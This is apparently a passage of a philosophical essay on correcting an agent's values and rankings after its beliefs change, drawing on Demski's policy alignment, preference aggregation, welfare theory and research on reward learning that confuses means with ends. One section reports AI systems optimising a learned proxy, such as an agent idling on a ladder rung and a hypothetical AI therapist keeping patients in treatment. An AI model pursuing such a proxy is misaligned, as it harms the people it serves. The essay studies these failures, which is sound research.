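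This reply depends on the formula having the person rank the helper's response to its evidence, rather than the bare act of buying a ticket. Buying a ticket is nearly always a waste of money, but the person may think that a helper with that sort of evidence is usually right. For the same reason, Demski thinks the poor quality of human beliefs is less of a problem than it looks. If people trust some algorithm's predictions more than their own, the helper can run the algorithm and act on its output, because that is what they would want.

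The commenter pressed the remaining case, in which a helper is right but the person has no reason to trust it. It seemed to follow, he said, that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers but had no chance to explain how it knew them shouldn't buy the ticket. Demski accepted something close to this. He said that even if an AI started with beliefs that matched the universe exactly, people might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. The commenter replied that if we could somehow give a machine the true beliefs and the true utility function, he would be happy with it, whether or not anyone could justify it.

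The commenter and Demski seem to be answering different questions. The commenter is asking which helper would produce the outcome the person values most, and by that standard the helper that buys the ticket is better. Demski is asking which helper a person could have good grounds to accept. His question is more useful to someone deciding what to build, who cannot check the machine's beliefs against the truth. But the person plainly values the money, so it doesn't follow that their values favour leaving the ticket unbought.

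Wei Dai raised a different doubt in the same discussion. If probabilities are objective, he would want the AI to use its greater intellect to find the correct ones. If they are more like a measure of how much he cares about each possible world, perhaps it should learn and use his. Demski replied that someone this unsure about probability would change their beliefs a great deal on hearing good philosophical arguments, and that a policy-aligned helper would allow for that. Demski has since said that he means the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, which may be quite different from the ones a machine could infer from their behaviour. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but it is then far from reproducing the rankings people actually hold.

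Another commenter offered a compromise. If forced to choose at once, he would build an AI that pursues human utility according to its own beliefs, but asks for clarification when the result diverges too far from what policy alignment would recommend. Demski agreed that policy alignment will have counterexamples, though he expected them to be harder to find than those to value learning. The compromise looks sensible when there is time to ask. In the plan example there is no time, so the builder still has to decide what the AI should do without an answer.

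### From another person's beliefs to one's own past beliefs

Policy alignment might also apply to an agent that is translating its own values, if we treat Fred's past self as the person who needs help and his present self as the helper. Present Fred would then have to do whatever past Fred would rank highest, and past Fred ranked A above B.

But the reply about the lottery ticket applies here too. Past Fred should rank ways of responding to evidence, and not just boxes. Suppose he is about to get a report that names one of the boxes and is right with probability *r*, wherever the diamond is. If the report names B, his probability for B should rise from 0.2 to

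$$\frac{0.2\,r}{0.2\,r + 0.8\,(1-r)}$$

For this to equal 0.95, *r* has to be about 0.987. By past Fred's own probabilities, the rule "ask for whichever box the report names" wins the diamond with probability 0.987, while "always ask for A" wins it with probability 0.8. So he would want his later self to follow the report. When Fred learns where the diamond is in this way, policy alignment with his past self gives the same answer as correcting.

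Demski modelled his proposal on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whichever policy looks best from a fixed set of starting beliefs. In most situations, including Fred's, such an agent behaves as if it were learning normally. An exception is *counterfactual mugging*, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands one way, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicted that the agent would have handed over the money when asked. Paying looks like a good policy before the toss but is a pure loss once the agent has lost the toss. Demski would have the helper pay if the human would have wanted that, but he says he accepts his own proposal only as far as he accepts updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely". Fred's diamond does not depend on what he would have done if the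 report had named A, so counterfactual mugging gives him no reason to keep asking for A.

Past Fred would object to the switch only if he distrusted whatever changed his mind, and he might. If Wei Dai's coin-collecting robot had been able to anticipate the prankster, it might well have wanted its later self to distrust any model that a stranger had installed. An old ranking can therefore serve as a warning. If the new values and beliefs together reverse a choice that the agent made confidently for years, the agent has reason to check how it acquired the new model before acting on it. The warning is useful even if the check shows that the new model is sound.

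The past self may also have had no opinion about the new evidence, because its model could not represent what the evidence shows. Demski sees a version of this problem for human beliefs, which may leave out important possibilities. This is normal in an ontological crisis. For example, the agent in the four-square corridor never considered what to do if there were five squares. (Under its old model, a fourth step right was unobjectionable, because it would have left the agent at the end.) The formula cannot be applied where the old model assigned no probability to something like the new one.

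The two cases also differ because the people in Demski's example still believe that the plan will fail, while Fred no longer believes that the diamond is in A. The people can argue, and they have a claim not to be overruled by a machine they can't check. If we adopt the compromise and ask Fred for clarification, he will answer from his new beliefs and tell us to open B. A past self may have some claim to respect, for example when it made a promise, but Fred's ranking of the boxes was not a promise. So Demski's argument doesn't support the same-choice version of the test for an agent's own values. It gives some support to consulting the old beliefs about whether to trust the change.

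### A duel that both sides want

Economists have studied the authority of rankings that depend on beliefs in a case where that authority should be strongest, when everyone has the same ranking. The *Pareto principle* holds that if every member of a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, test the principle with an example in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn. Either can back down. For each, winning has utility 1, calling off the duel has 0, and losing, which is fatal, has −5. Each is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win.

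If each man puts his chance of winning at 85 per cent, the duel has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 for each, so both prefer it to no duel. By the Pareto principle, society should prefer it too. But a man can expect to gain from fighting only if his actual chance of winning is above 5/6, which can't be true of both men. If the chances are even, each faces an expected loss of 2. They agree about the duel only because their contradictory beliefs offset their opposed desires.

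Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not use the agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place. We can say something similar about Fred. Finding that his ranking rested on a false belief removes one reason for giving him box A, but it does not show that he should not have the box, since he might turn out to like it.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2016, written in 1997) calls agreement of this kind "spurious unanimity". Mongin argues that an observer need not defer to people's agreement on a preference unless they also agree on their reasons. In his view, a preference by itself gives the observer no reason to rank one option above another. Even if everybody wants a certain bridge, it may redirect trade in ways that none of them considered. An observer who wants to be guided by people's preferences must therefore also look at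 their reasons, which under uncertainty are their probabilities and utilities.

The same pattern occurs in voting. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters deciding whether to adopt a two-thirds rule for passing an amendment. Supporters and opponents of the amendment each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them. Everyone therefore supports the rule, but one side will be disappointed with the result.

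Fred's case differs from these because his problem is a false belief, whereas Mongin's objection concerns how reasons are distributed between people and applies even when nobody is irrational or has bad reasons. If Fred and five friends all believed that the diamond was in A, their agreement would not be spurious in Mongin's sense, because they would share their reasons, but they would all be wrong. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) come closer to Fred's problem. They argue that people's beliefs can be wrong but their tastes cannot, so a trade that depends on incompatible beliefs may show that somebody is mistaken. They would count unanimous preferences only where a single set of beliefs could make sense of everyone's preference. No such set exists for the duellists, but one does for Fred and his friends, so even this stricter rule would count their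 mistaken preference. A translator has to check whether the belief was true, which these conditions on unanimity don't require.

The duel does support a version of the preservation test, though. In place of the full Pareto principle, Gilboa and colleagues propose a restricted one, which applies only to options whose outcomes everybody thinks equally probable. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. (The weights on probabilities must add up to 1.)

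We can treat old Fred and new Fred as two members of a small society who have the same desires but different beliefs. The restricted principle then resembles the unaffected-rankings version of the test. It would require the translator to preserve Fred's ranking of bets on a coin that both models treat as fair, but not his ranking of the boxes. It also doesn't fix the weights, so the translator may take all the probabilities from the new model and none from the old. Even with equal weights, the probability that the diamond is in B would be 0.575, and Fred would ask for B.

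Fred's case also resembles those covered by a companion principle, described in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025). Under this principle, society must respect unanimity when people's tastes over the relevant outcomes agree, whatever their beliefs. Old Fred and new Fred have the same tastes, and both prefer box A to the empty tin, so the principle preserves that ranking.

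Agreement between two sets of beliefs still does not prove that they are right. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the restricted principle can force society to adopt a ranking that everyone would give up if they pooled what they know. Suppose someone draws a card from a set numbered 1 to 4. Ann has learned that it is 1 or 2, and Bob has learned that it is 1 or 3. Each thinks the probability that the card is 1 or 4 is one half, so each is indifferent between betting on 1 or 4 and betting on a fair coin. The restricted principle makes society indifferent as well. But if Ann and Bob pooled what they know, they would see that the card is 1 and that the bet on 1 or 4 is certain to win.

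An agent that changes its world model could be in the same position if it discards the old model's evidence along with its conclusions. Its old and new models might then agree on a probability that neither would assign given all the evidence, and the unaffected-rankings version would preserve a mistake. The agent can avoid this by recording what it observed as well as what it preferred.

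## Keeping the ends and correcting beliefs about means

If Fred's ranking of the boxes has to change, the smallest correction is to keep all of his final desires and recompute his instrumental ones from his new beliefs.

### The argument in steps

1. An agent has an instrumental desire because it has some final desire and believes that the thing it instrumentally wants will help to satisfy it.
2. If that belief proves false, the agent loses its grounds for the instrumental desire, unless some other belief or desire also supports it.
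3. The agent keeps its grounds for the final desire, which never rested on the belief about means.
4. A translator should change an agent's values only where the agent has lost its grounds for them.
5. So a translator should keep the agent's final desires at their old strengths and work out the instrumental ones afresh.

For Fred, this means keeping the diamond's value at 1 and using the new probabilities, so that asking for B is worth 0.95 and asking for A is worth 0.05. The translator needs only his desire for the diamond and these probabilities, so it doesn't have to guess what he would say if he knew everything.

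The correction changes few if any ends, but it may change many rankings. Suppose Fred had also bought a crowbar that fits box A and turned down an offer to swap the boxes. Correcting his belief about the diamond removes the preferences behind both choices. It may also give him a new preference, such as wanting the key to box B.

Premise 1 is close to a thesis in the philosophy of mind that Cox (2020) examines in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* and credits chiefly to Michael Smith. On this thesis, an instrumental desire is at least partly made up of the final desire and the means-end belief that explain it. If so, Fred's desire for box A cannot outlast his belief about the diamond. If the belief only causes the desire, he might still feel drawn to box A for a while after losing the belief. The argument still applies in that case, because premise 2 concerns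 what supports a desire, not how long it lasts.

Premise 3 is more fragile. It fails if Fred's final desire is for "box A, the box with the diamond", because then the description of what he wants contains the error. It also gives the wrong result for the avenger who now wants Joe to suffer even if Joe is innocent. A false belief produced his desire, but the smallest correction keeps it because it is final.

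### Mistaken desires without an idealised agent

Philosophers of welfare have argued about desires like Fred's. Murphy (1999) observes in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most defenders of desire theories had come to agree that a person's well-being depends on what they would want if they were better informed, not on what they actually want. Murphy defends the simple theory, on which actual desires count.

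Murphy considers two reasons for moving to the knowledge-based version: actual desires may rest on false beliefs, and a person may lack a desire only because they lack some true belief. He thinks that neither justifies the move, and that the simple theory has a principled way of dealing with desires based on false beliefs.

Heathwood shows how this can work. His opponents argue that satisfying some desires, which they call defective, does not make a person better off, and that this would be impossible if welfare consisted in getting what one actually wants. He replies that "better off" has two senses. Something is *intrinsically* bad for a person if, of two lives otherwise exactly alike, the one that contains it is worse. It is bad *all things considered* if the person's life would be worse with it than without it, including all the consequences.

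In his example, a thirsty man stands beside a polluted river. If the man's desire to quench his thirst has strength 5, and the illness from drinking would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 12, then drinking scores 5 − 12 = −7. Not drinking scores −5, because his thirst remains. His own desires therefore imply that drinking is a bad idea, although quenching his thirst is good in itself. A better-informed version of the man would reach the same verdict, but the theory doesn't have to refer to one.

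The man's ranking of drinking above waiting was mistaken by the standard of things he already wanted, so a translator can correct it without imposing anything on him. Heathwood gives a similar answer to the worry that advertising or brainwashing produces desires at odds with a person's "true self". He thinks a desire can be at odds with the true self only in the sense that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires.

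However, his method can correct more than false beliefs. In another of his cases, a man knows that he ought to see the dentist but does not want to go. His desires over his whole life, added together, favour going, because toothache would frustrate so many of them. He has made no factual mistake, but a translator that re-ranked all his options by their total effect on his final desires would still overrule his refusal. To correct only beliefs, the translator should recompute only the rankings that depended on a false belief.

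What is good for someone can also differ from what they want. Heathwood counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has that desire when they get what they wanted. He needs this condition to deal with what Henry Sidgwick called "Dead Sea apples", things we want intensely until we have them. On this theory, Fred gains nothing from getting the diamond if he will stop caring about it as soon as he holds it. But he wants the diamond now, and the smallest correction keeps that desire.

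These arguments work best when some other desire opposes the mistaken one. If a man's only strong desire is a final desire that grew out of a false belief, his other desires may give no reason against satisfying it. Heathwood accepts that getting what you want is good for you even in some very unattractive cases, including a terrorist's. He also says that the simple theory he defends is probably false for another reason, involving desires about things remote from the person's own life. In the later *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, he distinguishes wanting something in the sense of being disposed to go after it from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that the difference matters for welfare. A translator with only a list of past choices would have trouble telling the two apart.

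Murphy's second reason, about missing desires, is less of a problem for the smallest correction than it may seem. Fred lacks a desire for the key to box B only because he doesn't know what is in the box, and recomputing supplies that desire. But recomputing cannot supply a new final desire for something Fred would love if he had ever come across it. The dispute over whether such desires should count continues, and *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends informed preferences over actual ones.

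### What happens when a means is taken for an end

To make the smallest correction, a translator has to know which desires are final. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what can happen when a machine gets this wrong. In its introductory example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them better, but look for healthier ice cream if she prefers ice cream and eats vegetables for her health.

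They state the difference in terms of reward and value. The reward *r*(*s*) of a state *s* is what being in that state is worth in itself, so it expresses final desires (which they call terminal goals). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the person prefers policies with a higher average reward per step in the long run. Let $r_*$ be the highest average that any policy can reach. The value of a state is then

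$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \uparrow 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\bigl(r(S_t) - r_*\bigr) \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step *t* and the agent follows the best policy. In words, it is how far the agent can expect to run ahead of the long-run average if it starts from *s*. (The discount factor γ, which is just below 1, makes the infinite sum behave.) A state can have high value and low reward, like the dentist's chair.

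A machine usually works with a proxy, an estimate $\hat r$ of the true reward. Marklund and colleagues say that the proxy *conflates* reward and value if there are numbers *c* > 0, *k* and β, with β above 0 and at most 1, such that

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy is the value function. The constants *c* and *k* are included because multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best.

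One might expect a little conflation to be harmless, or even useful, since the machine would get some credit for being in places that people think promising. Their main example, which has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay", shows that it can be disastrous:

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. Moving succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the instrumental goal. Otherwise it remains where it is.
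- At the *instrumental goal*, the reward is −1. Moving takes the agent to the terminal goal, and staying keeps it in place.
- At the *terminal goal*, the reward is a large number *M*. The agent then returns to the common state whichever action it chooses.

The best policy is to always move. With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent waits an average of 100 steps in the common state, then receives a reward of −1 at the instrumental goal and 100 at the terminal goal. The total reward is 99 over 102 steps, so $r_*$ is about 0.97. The worst policy is to move out of the common state and then stay at the instrumental goal forever, which gives an average reward of −1.

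Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97.06 and the terminal goal about 99.03. The instrumental goal's value is this high because an agent there has skipped a wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.97 on average. So the state with the lowest reward is almost as valuable as the one with the highest.

Suppose a machine maximises the average of a proxy with *c* = 1 and the common state set to 0. The proxy reward at the instrumental goal is −1 + 98.06β, and the machine will compare collecting this reward at every step with going round the cycle.

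| Degree of conflation β | Proxy average from staying at the instrumental goal | Proxy average from the cycle | What the machine does | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true reward) | −1 | 0.97 | Cycles | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | Cycles | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 3.90 | 1.02 | Stays | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | Stays | −1 |

The machine switches to the worst possible policy when β reaches about 0.0203, at which point the proxy is still 98 per cent reward and only a little over 2 per cent value. The critical degree is roughly ε + 1/*M*, so it shrinks towards zero as the terminal goal becomes rarer and more rewarding.

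The first theorem in the paper generalises this to any minimum degree of conflation, however small. If *M* is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The bounds in the proof are conservative, since with *M* = 100 they guarantee this result only for degrees above 0.3, whereas in the calculation above it occurs from 0.0203.

Each policy settles into some division of its time between the three states, and no policy can spend more than about 1 per cent of its time at the terminal goal. Geometrically, the possible divisions therefore form a very flat triangle. Its corners represent staying in the common state, staying at the instrumental goal, and following the cycle, with the cycle's corner only slightly above the other two. Even a slight tilt in the direction of the reward changes which corner is best.

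Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for this example, but they expect similar trouble in any environment where the highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. In an experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. Its learned reward function rewarded it for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. A more practical case, though a hypothetical one, is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. If it earned proxy reward whenever a patient held off a compulsion for a minute, it might keep prompting one-minute abstentions and never cure anybody, since a cured patient would need no more sessions. Marklund and colleagues concede that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for cases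 like these.

### How a learner ends up rewarding the means

Researchers often teach machines a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which clip they prefer. Interpreting the answers requires a model of how people choose. The usual model scores each clip by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what will happen after the clip ends. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure and every step costs 1. One clip lasts one step and ends at the left-hand edge of a grid, and another lasts two steps. By partial return the first is better, at −1 against −2. But most people would prefer whichever clip brings the robot closer to the treasure. The *bootstrapped return* allows for this by adding a term for the future:

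$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action taken at step *t*, $s_T$ is the state in which the clip ends, and *V* is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come from there. The estimate may be wrong. Suppose one person thinks that the left-hand edge is a dead end and expects 4 more from it, compared with 7 from where the longer clip ends. The scores are then 3 and 5, so this person chooses the longer clip. A second person has the same goal but believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. If this person expects 9 from the left-hand edge, the shorter clip scores 8 and wins. (Marklund and Van Roy also show that, under certain assumptions, a learner using this model can recover the goal the two people share.)

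The 2025 paper analyzes the case where people choose by bootstrapped return but the learner assumes partial return. Its second theorem covers pairs of single-step clips that start from the same state. The person's score for each clip is the reward of the first state plus the value of the second. Both clips share the first state, so its reward cancels, and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The learner makes the same subtraction but treats the remaining difference as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward therefore equals the person's value function *V* plus a constant.

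The proof depends on the learner crediting a clip for the state in which it ends. Without that state, nothing in the learner's model would explain the choice. Marklund and colleagues say that with longer clips, the method recovers some mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

In the three-state example, this learner would assign about 97.06 to the instrumental goal and 99.03 to the terminal goal, relative to the common state. A machine trained on those figures would stay at the instrumental goal. A third theorem shows that *M* doesn't have to be large for pure value to cause this harm. With ε = 0.01, any *M* above about 1.01 produces the same result.

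### The extra harm from a false belief

The first and third theorems use the value function $V_*$, which is computed from the true workings of the environment. The people in the example are right that the instrumental goal leads to the terminal one, and all of the harm comes from treating the instrumental goal as a terminal one.

However, the second theorem puts no condition on *V*, so it also applies to people who are wrong about means. For example, a learner might watch Fred, under his old beliefs, compare having box A with having box B before either is open. He values them at 0.8 and 0.2, so the learner concludes that having box A is more rewarding in itself by 0.6. If the learner later finds out that the diamond is almost certainly in B, it keeps this conclusion, because it takes Fred to have wanted the box itself rather than the diamond.

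Because Fred's belief about the diamond was false, the machine pursues something that isn't a means to anything he wants. If he had been right, a machine that rewarded him for having the box might never open it, but he would at least have the right box. The mistake is also much harder to correct now. While it was a belief about boxes, one look inside would have corrected it, but evidence about boxes doesn't change a reward function. A learner of this kind reproduces Fred's past ranking without anyone having decided that it should.

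The paper does not work out this second harm, and neither does *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a later set of Stanford lecture notes from December 2025. The notes repeat the paper's definition, three-state example and first theorem, and refer readers to the paper (listed as forthcoming at the 2026 AAAI conference) for the proof. Van Roy does raise the related difficulty that the states in a person's head may not match those in the machine's model. The learner then has to find out which states the person attaches rewards to, as well as how large the rewards are. This is close to the problem of value translation, and the smallest correction doesn't solve it because that correction assumes the new model can express the old ends.

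### When means and ends are hard to separate

The boundary between ends and means is clear in chess. As the lecture notes point out, a player who cares only about winning protects the queen only because it helps to win. Most people's desires are harder to divide this way. Alice may eat vegetables partly because she likes them and partly for her health, and she may value her health both for its own sake and for what it lets her do.

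A mixed desire is not in itself a problem. Suppose vegetables are worth 2 to Alice for their taste and 5 for the health she expects from them, while ice cream is worth 4 for its taste alone. She ranks vegetables first, by 7 to 4. If the health benefit turns out to be imaginary, the translator removes the 5 and keeps the 2, so ice cream comes first. If she had instead valued the taste of vegetables at 5 and their health benefit at 2, vegetables would still come first after the correction, by 5 to 4.

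The objection is stronger if there is no fact about how the 7 divides, perhaps because Alice has never distinguished the two motives. Then there is no single smallest correction, and the translator can keep only the conclusions that hold on every reasonable division. If her liking for the taste might be worth anything from 1 to 3, ice cream ranks first on every division. If it might be worth anything from 2 to 6, the translator should leave the matter open or ask her.

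How much harm an error in separating means from ends does depends on what the agent can do with it. Fred makes one choice between two boxes. If a translator wrongly gave him an extra utility of 0.02 for having box A, asking for A would be worth 0.07 and asking for B would still be worth 0.95. In the three-state example, an error of 2 per cent was enough to ruin the outcome because the machine can collect the mistaken reward at every step, while the thing that matters happens only about once in a hundred steps. So a rough division between means and ends may be good enough for a few isolated choices, but it is far from good enough for a machine that will optimise for a long time in a setting where it can keep collecting reward for the means.

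### When the new belief is uncertain

Fred's new model may be wrong too, which is a good reason not to treat correction as a switch from one fixed ranking to its opposite. If *p* is the probability that the diamond is in A, the strength of Fred's preference for A over B is 2*p* − 1. This was 0.6 under his old model and is −0.9 under his new one.

Suppose he has only partly accepted the new model, and gives it a probability of *w* and the old one 1 − *w*. Then *p* is 0.8 − 0.75*w*. At *w* = 0.3, he still prefers A, but by 0.15 instead of 0.6. His ranking reverses only when *w* passes 0.4. The strength of his preference changes gradually, and for small changes of belief the corrected ranking will be the same as the old one.

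The smallest correction can handle this if the translator stores Fred's desire for the diamond and recalculates whenever his probabilities change. The translator should not store "Fred prefers B" as a new fact about his values, because that would repeat the original error with a different box. Uncertainty also gives Fred a reason to avoid steps he cannot undo. Even at *w* = 1 there is a 5 per cent chance that the diamond is in A, so if putting box A in a cupboard takes almost no effort, he should do that rather than let anyone burn it.

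## What the agent would want with full information

The smallest correction leaves an agent's final desires as they were. Many philosophers since the nineteenth century have thought that facts are relevant to those desires too. On a *full-information account*, what is good for an agent, or what it really prefers, depends on what it would want if it were fully informed and reasoning well. A translator who accepted such an account would have a general argument for correcting past rankings, but might have to change much more than Fred's ranking of the boxes.

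### From Sidgwick's forecast to Railton's adviser

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up the account in steps. The simple theory counts actual desires, which fails for someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. The next version therefore counts only what the person would desire with full information about the thing and its consequences. But the person might not understand the information, and no description of two films will tell them how each would affect them. Further versions therefore also give the person better understanding, experience of every life open to them, and the ability to choose sensible means to their ends.

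*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) quotes an early definition of the good by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. On this definition, the good is what a person would desire if they thought they could get it by choice and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. The emotional part of the forecast adds a lot, because an emigrant may know that life abroad is lonely and still have no idea how it will feel in the second winter.

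In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt replaced the forecast with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which a person can carry out without a therapist. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The procedure excludes prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and relaxation techniques, because Brandt wanted only facts and logic to affect the person's desires. A desire is rational if it would survive this procedure, and irrational otherwise.

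Brandt's results therefore depend on how a person's desires respond to repeated exposure to the relevant facts. He admits that some desires are so firmly learned in childhood that nothing will extinguish them, and these count as rational. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers, and of an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, would then count as rational too. He suggests a third class, non-rational desires, that exposure does not affect. The label hardly matters for a translator, because if no fact would shift the alcoholic's craving, correcting his factual errors will leave it in place, whether or not he would be better off without it.

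The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences from their *true* ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A past ranking records manifest preferences, so a translator looking for true ones should treat it only as evidence.

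In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin counts a desire as informed if the person appreciates the true nature of its object, which need not require knowing every fact. According to Shemmer, Griffin also thinks that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable. On that view, whether a desire is reasonable depends on whether its object is good, whereas for Brandt and Railton things are good because an informed person would desire them.

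Peter Railton's version deals with a gap between the informed person and the actual one. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer would want to tackle hard mathematical problems if he had learned enough to enjoy proving theorems, but it doesn't follow that he should spend his evenings on them as he is. The informed self may also lack desires that the actual self needs. If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would have no wish to look inside the boxes, but he doesn't know, so he should look.

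Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. He imagines an individual, A, and a counterpart, A+, who is A with complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's collected essays, adds that the claim about A+ is true because of A's own dispositions, so the account doesn't require anyone to actually know everything.

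Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie even though he has no desire for them.

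Yudkowsky starts from a similar thought in his proposal for what a superintelligent machine should aim at. He distinguishes a person's decision from their *volition*, roughly what they would decide if they knew more. But he also asks what people would want if they thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together, and he would have the machine act only where humankind's extrapolated wishes agree. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. If Fred would repudiate the murder once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky leaves it out of Fred's volition. This could be so even if Fred had no false beliefs about Steve, so a translator who adopted the whole proposal would do much more than correct errors.

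### The argument for correcting

The argument from these accounts to correcting past rankings can run as follows, with Fred as the example:

1. A faithful translation states what the agent really prefers, which may differ from what it has chosen or asked for.
2. What an agent really prefers is what it would prefer if it knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.
3. If Fred knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, he would prefer box B to box A.
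4. So Fred really prefers box B, even while he is asking for box A.
5. So a faithful translation ranks B above A.

This argument has an advantage over the argument for the smallest correction because it does not require separating Fred's means from his ends. Even if there is no fact about how much of Alice's liking for vegetables comes from taste and how much from health, there may be a fact about what she would choose if she learned that they did nothing for her health. If so, the translator can use that fact.

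Premise 2 is the most doubtful. Most of these accounts were theories of well-being, and a person's values usually extend beyond their own well-being. Sobel notes that full-information theorists often count only some informed desires toward a person's good, to leave room for self-sacrifice. For example, a well-informed mother may want to give a kidney to her son even though she will be worse off. A translator who considered only her own good would drop this desire and get her values badly wrong. Premise 2 therefore has to cover all of an agent's informed preferences, as Harsanyi's distinction does.

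The argument also leaves the word "relevant" largely unexamined. We know from the story what Fred would want if he learned where the diamond is, but not what he would want if he learned everything, and the two might differ.

### Facts that change final desires

Lonnie's case doesn't establish that information can change final desires. He may want milk only because he expects it to make him feel better, in which case Lonnie-Plus is correcting a belief about means. Sobel's example is someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if she tasted it. Here too, one could say that she always wanted tasty things and didn't know that pineapple was one of them.

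Donald Hubin defends a theory of this kind, which Sobel discusses, that gives authority only to actual intrinsic desires. If someone gets what they thought they wanted and is disappointed, that is a sign that they never intrinsically desired it. On Hubin's view, a full-information account and the smallest correction would agree in many cases where they seem to differ.

A harder case for Hubin comes from Connie Rosati's work. Norlin's (1995) review of it describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults and has no empathy for them. She would need empathy to fully grasp how uncomfortable she makes them, but if she acquired it, she would probably start to mind their discomfort for its own sake. The information, or what it takes to absorb it, would then have given her a new end, even if tact served none of her earlier desires.

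Brandt's procedure can also remove ends. He tests desires that would persist even if the person stopped thinking about consequences. Suppose a man has disliked dogs since one bit him when he was four. He doesn't expect them to bite, but he can't bear having them near. Brandt would call the dislike irrational if it would fade after the man repeatedly and vividly recalled what most dogs are like. The smallest correction would keep the dislike, since no belief about means supports it.

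A change of world model could have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose an agent's old model represents animals as machines that feel nothing, and its new one represents them as able to suffer. If the agent already had a final desire that nothing should suffer, recomputing will extend its concern to animals. If it cared only about human suffering, the smallest correction will leave it indifferent to animal suffering. On a full-information account, the answer depends on how the agent would respond if it fully appreciated what animals feel, and it might come to care about them.

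### No single vivid picture of a fact

Velleman (1988) objects to Brandt that a fact has no single vivid representation, and that different representations can lead to different desires. Suppose ten in every hundred patients die during an operation. Someone considering it could read the percentage, picture ninety people walking out of the hospital, or watch a film of one funeral. The film is the most vivid and would probably put them off the operation most. This leaves open which version should decide what they really want.

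Sobel doesn't address Velleman's objection in these terms, but his reason for idealising suggests a reply. He thinks the point of giving someone information and experience is to help them understand accurately what an option would be like. By that standard the film is a poor representation, because it conveys the grief well but the odds badly. The standard rules out some representations but probably leaves more than one, because accuracy doesn't settle how long someone should dwell on the ninety survivors and how long on the ten deaths.

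A translator can handle some of this uncertainty by making only those changes that would follow under every fair presentation of the facts. Fred's case meets this test because he will ask for B whether he reads that the diamond is in B, sees a photograph of it or opens the box. The patient's ranking may depend on how the facts are presented, and if it does, the translator has no good reason to choose one presentation over another.

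### One judge for many lives

A full-information account needs someone who can compare all the lives open to a person. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by the essayist gwern, reconstructs the argument. A judge who does not live a life may miss what only living it would reveal. To avoid this, the judge could live the lives in series, either remembering them all or having amnesia about each before starting the next.

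Sobel's example of a first kiss shows a problem with having the judge live each possible life in turn. After many first kisses, the judge can no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Giving the judge amnesia between lives avoids that problem, but the judge may then reach different verdicts at different stages, and the account has no rule for combining those verdicts.

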